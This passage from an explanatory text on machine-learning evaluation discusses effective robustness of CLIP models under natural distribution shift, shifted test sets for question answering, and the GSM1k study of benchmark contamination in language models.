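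and ρ is the model's actual shifted accuracy minus $\beta(x,y)$. The line becomes a plane.

Suppose model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on a test set of web pictures. Model B, trained on web pictures, scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the web set. Both score 50% on the shifted set. Compared with their ImageNet scores, A loses 20 points and B loses none, but the losses are reversed when compared with their scores on the web set. With $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.424$, the plane predicts the 50% that both models score, so neither has effective robustness.

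The researchers built the second standard set automatically, by matching captions to ImageNet class names. To fit the plane, they trained models on different amounts of ImageNet, on about 15 million pairs from YFCC or LAION, and on mixtures of these datasets. The results below are for 14 models trained only on LAION, with $R^2$ calculated over all 107 models in that comparison.

| Shifted set | Average ρ, ImageNet as the only standard set | Average ρ, both standard sets | $R^2$, one set → two |
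|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.992 → 0.999 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | 0.849 → 0.906 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | 0.216 → 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | 0.281 → 0.937 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 | |

For models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points. Models trained on ImageNet had looked worse than average, but they also moved to about zero in both comparisons, so web training no longer gave an advantage in the ranking.

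Adding a second predictor always improves the fit somewhat, but that alone would not explain a rise from 0.216 to 0.982. The plane also worked fairly well for models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. The average ρ of some larger public CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. LAION models fine-tuned with WiSE-FT, a method that combines a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, still had an average ρ of 4.7 points. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from that result because it isn't clear what the training distribution of such a combined network is.

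They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers. That is true by their measure, but the measure is narrower than what most users want to know. A standard set drawn from LAION will include some drawings, because LAION does. A model that is good at drawings therefore scores higher on the standard set, and the plane then predicts a higher score on ImageNet-Sketch. The result does establish that CLIP's training brings no special robustness beyond what its data explain, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. A museum that wants to sort its drawings should still prefer the LAION model, since it gets more of them right.

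The method is also limited in practice because it requires a test set from each model's training distribution. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply it properly to the original CLIP, whose training data are private. In their 2026 work on screen and print photographs, Wei and colleagues likewise point out that the choice of reference distribution affects these relations.

### New test sets for language models

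*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applied the same procedure to text, using SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. The researchers built new test sets, including ones from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They scored answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. If the reference is "late spring 1859" and the model answers "spring 1859", those shares are 100% and 67%, and F1 is 80%.

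People scored 0.1 points lower on the newspaper articles than on SQuAD, 2.9 lower on Reddit and 3.0 lower on Amazon. Models were much less robust than people on two of the three shifts, and people beat the best model on every new set. As with ImageNetV2, the human scores show that the new questions were not simply much harder.

Unlike models trained on a known dataset, large language models learn from text gathered across the web, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affects scores on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write a replacement, GSM1k, without help from any language model. For each new problem, the writers saw three GSM8k problems and had to write one that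 took the same number of steps to solve.

Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and 1,205 remained after the researchers matched the size of the answers to GSM8k's. When people saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k is probably no harder.

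The researchers tested models between April and July 2024. Some scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the drops were concentrated in certain model families. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both sets. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, every model lost accuracy and the ranking hardly changed, as one would expect if the new images differed from the old ones. A drop that affects only some developers' models suggests that the cause is how those developers trained or chose them.

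Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. A simple calculation shows how much memorising such a drop might involve. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new problems and has also memorised a share $m$ of the benchmark, whatever the difficulty. Its benchmark score is

$$0.70 + 0.30\,m,$$

because memorising helps only with problems it would otherwise get wrong. An 8-point gap then means that $m$ is about 27%.

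Equal scores on GSM8k and on new problems don't show that a leading model has never seen the benchmark. Some leading models already scored over 95% on GSM8k. By the same calculation, a model that can solve 95% of new problems would gain only 1.3 points from memorising 27% of the benchmark, which is about the margin of error for a set of 1,205 problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or come from developers who are more careful about their data. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

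To look for leaked questions more directly, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8k's test problems:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the next piece of text, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. Models usually give higher values to text they have seen in training. Across models, these values had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. (The paper also calls this figure an $r^2$, which would imply a stronger relation.) Leaked questions therefore probably explain part of the drop but not all of it.

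Some models don't fit this pattern. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest values of all the models, yet similar drops. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with automatically generated feedback on its reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low value. It may have learned the right steps from this feedback without seeing the questions themselves. The Llemma models had high values and almost no drop, and their developers had found only a few GSM8k problems in the published training data. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by collecting training problems in the benchmark's style or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it. Recht and colleagues looked for this last kind of tuning on ImageNet and mostly didn't find it.

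### Tests for current models

Researchers still use the ImageNet variants to evaluate new models. *U-JEPA* (2026), a framework for training on several kinds of data, specifies tests on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, but among only 200 on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Choosing among 200 is easier, so one can't compare ImageNet-R scores between papers without checking how many classes each model chose among.

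Researchers can also compare training methods while keeping the data fixed. Yao and colleagues trained CLIP, an existing variant of it, and their own new method from scratch on CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned pictures, with the same type of image network and 64 passes through the data. If these models perform differently on natural shifts, the reason can't be that one saw more drawings than another. However, a method that helps with 3 million pictures may make no difference with a billion.

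The developers of many of the strongest models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't remove training pictures that resemble the test pictures or build a standard test set that matches the training data. A high score on an old public benchmark is then hard to interpret, because it could reflect better recognition, similar pictures in the training data, or both.

New test items remove some of the doubt about whether a model was trained on the test. CLIP's training data can't include ObjectNet's photographs, for example, because they were taken after those data end. For text, Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95% on it. They still had to send the questions to companies to test their models, so they held back a few extra problems that had passed the same checks, in case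 the main set leaked.

A model can't have trained on copies of newly made test items, but it may still have trained on many similar ones. Newly drawn sketches, for example, would be an ordinary kind of picture for a model trained on LAION. To test a model on unfamiliar data, a tester has to choose a kind that is rare on the web, as handwritten digits were in CLIP's training set. A hospital or factory may already have such data, such as scans or camera images that it has never published.
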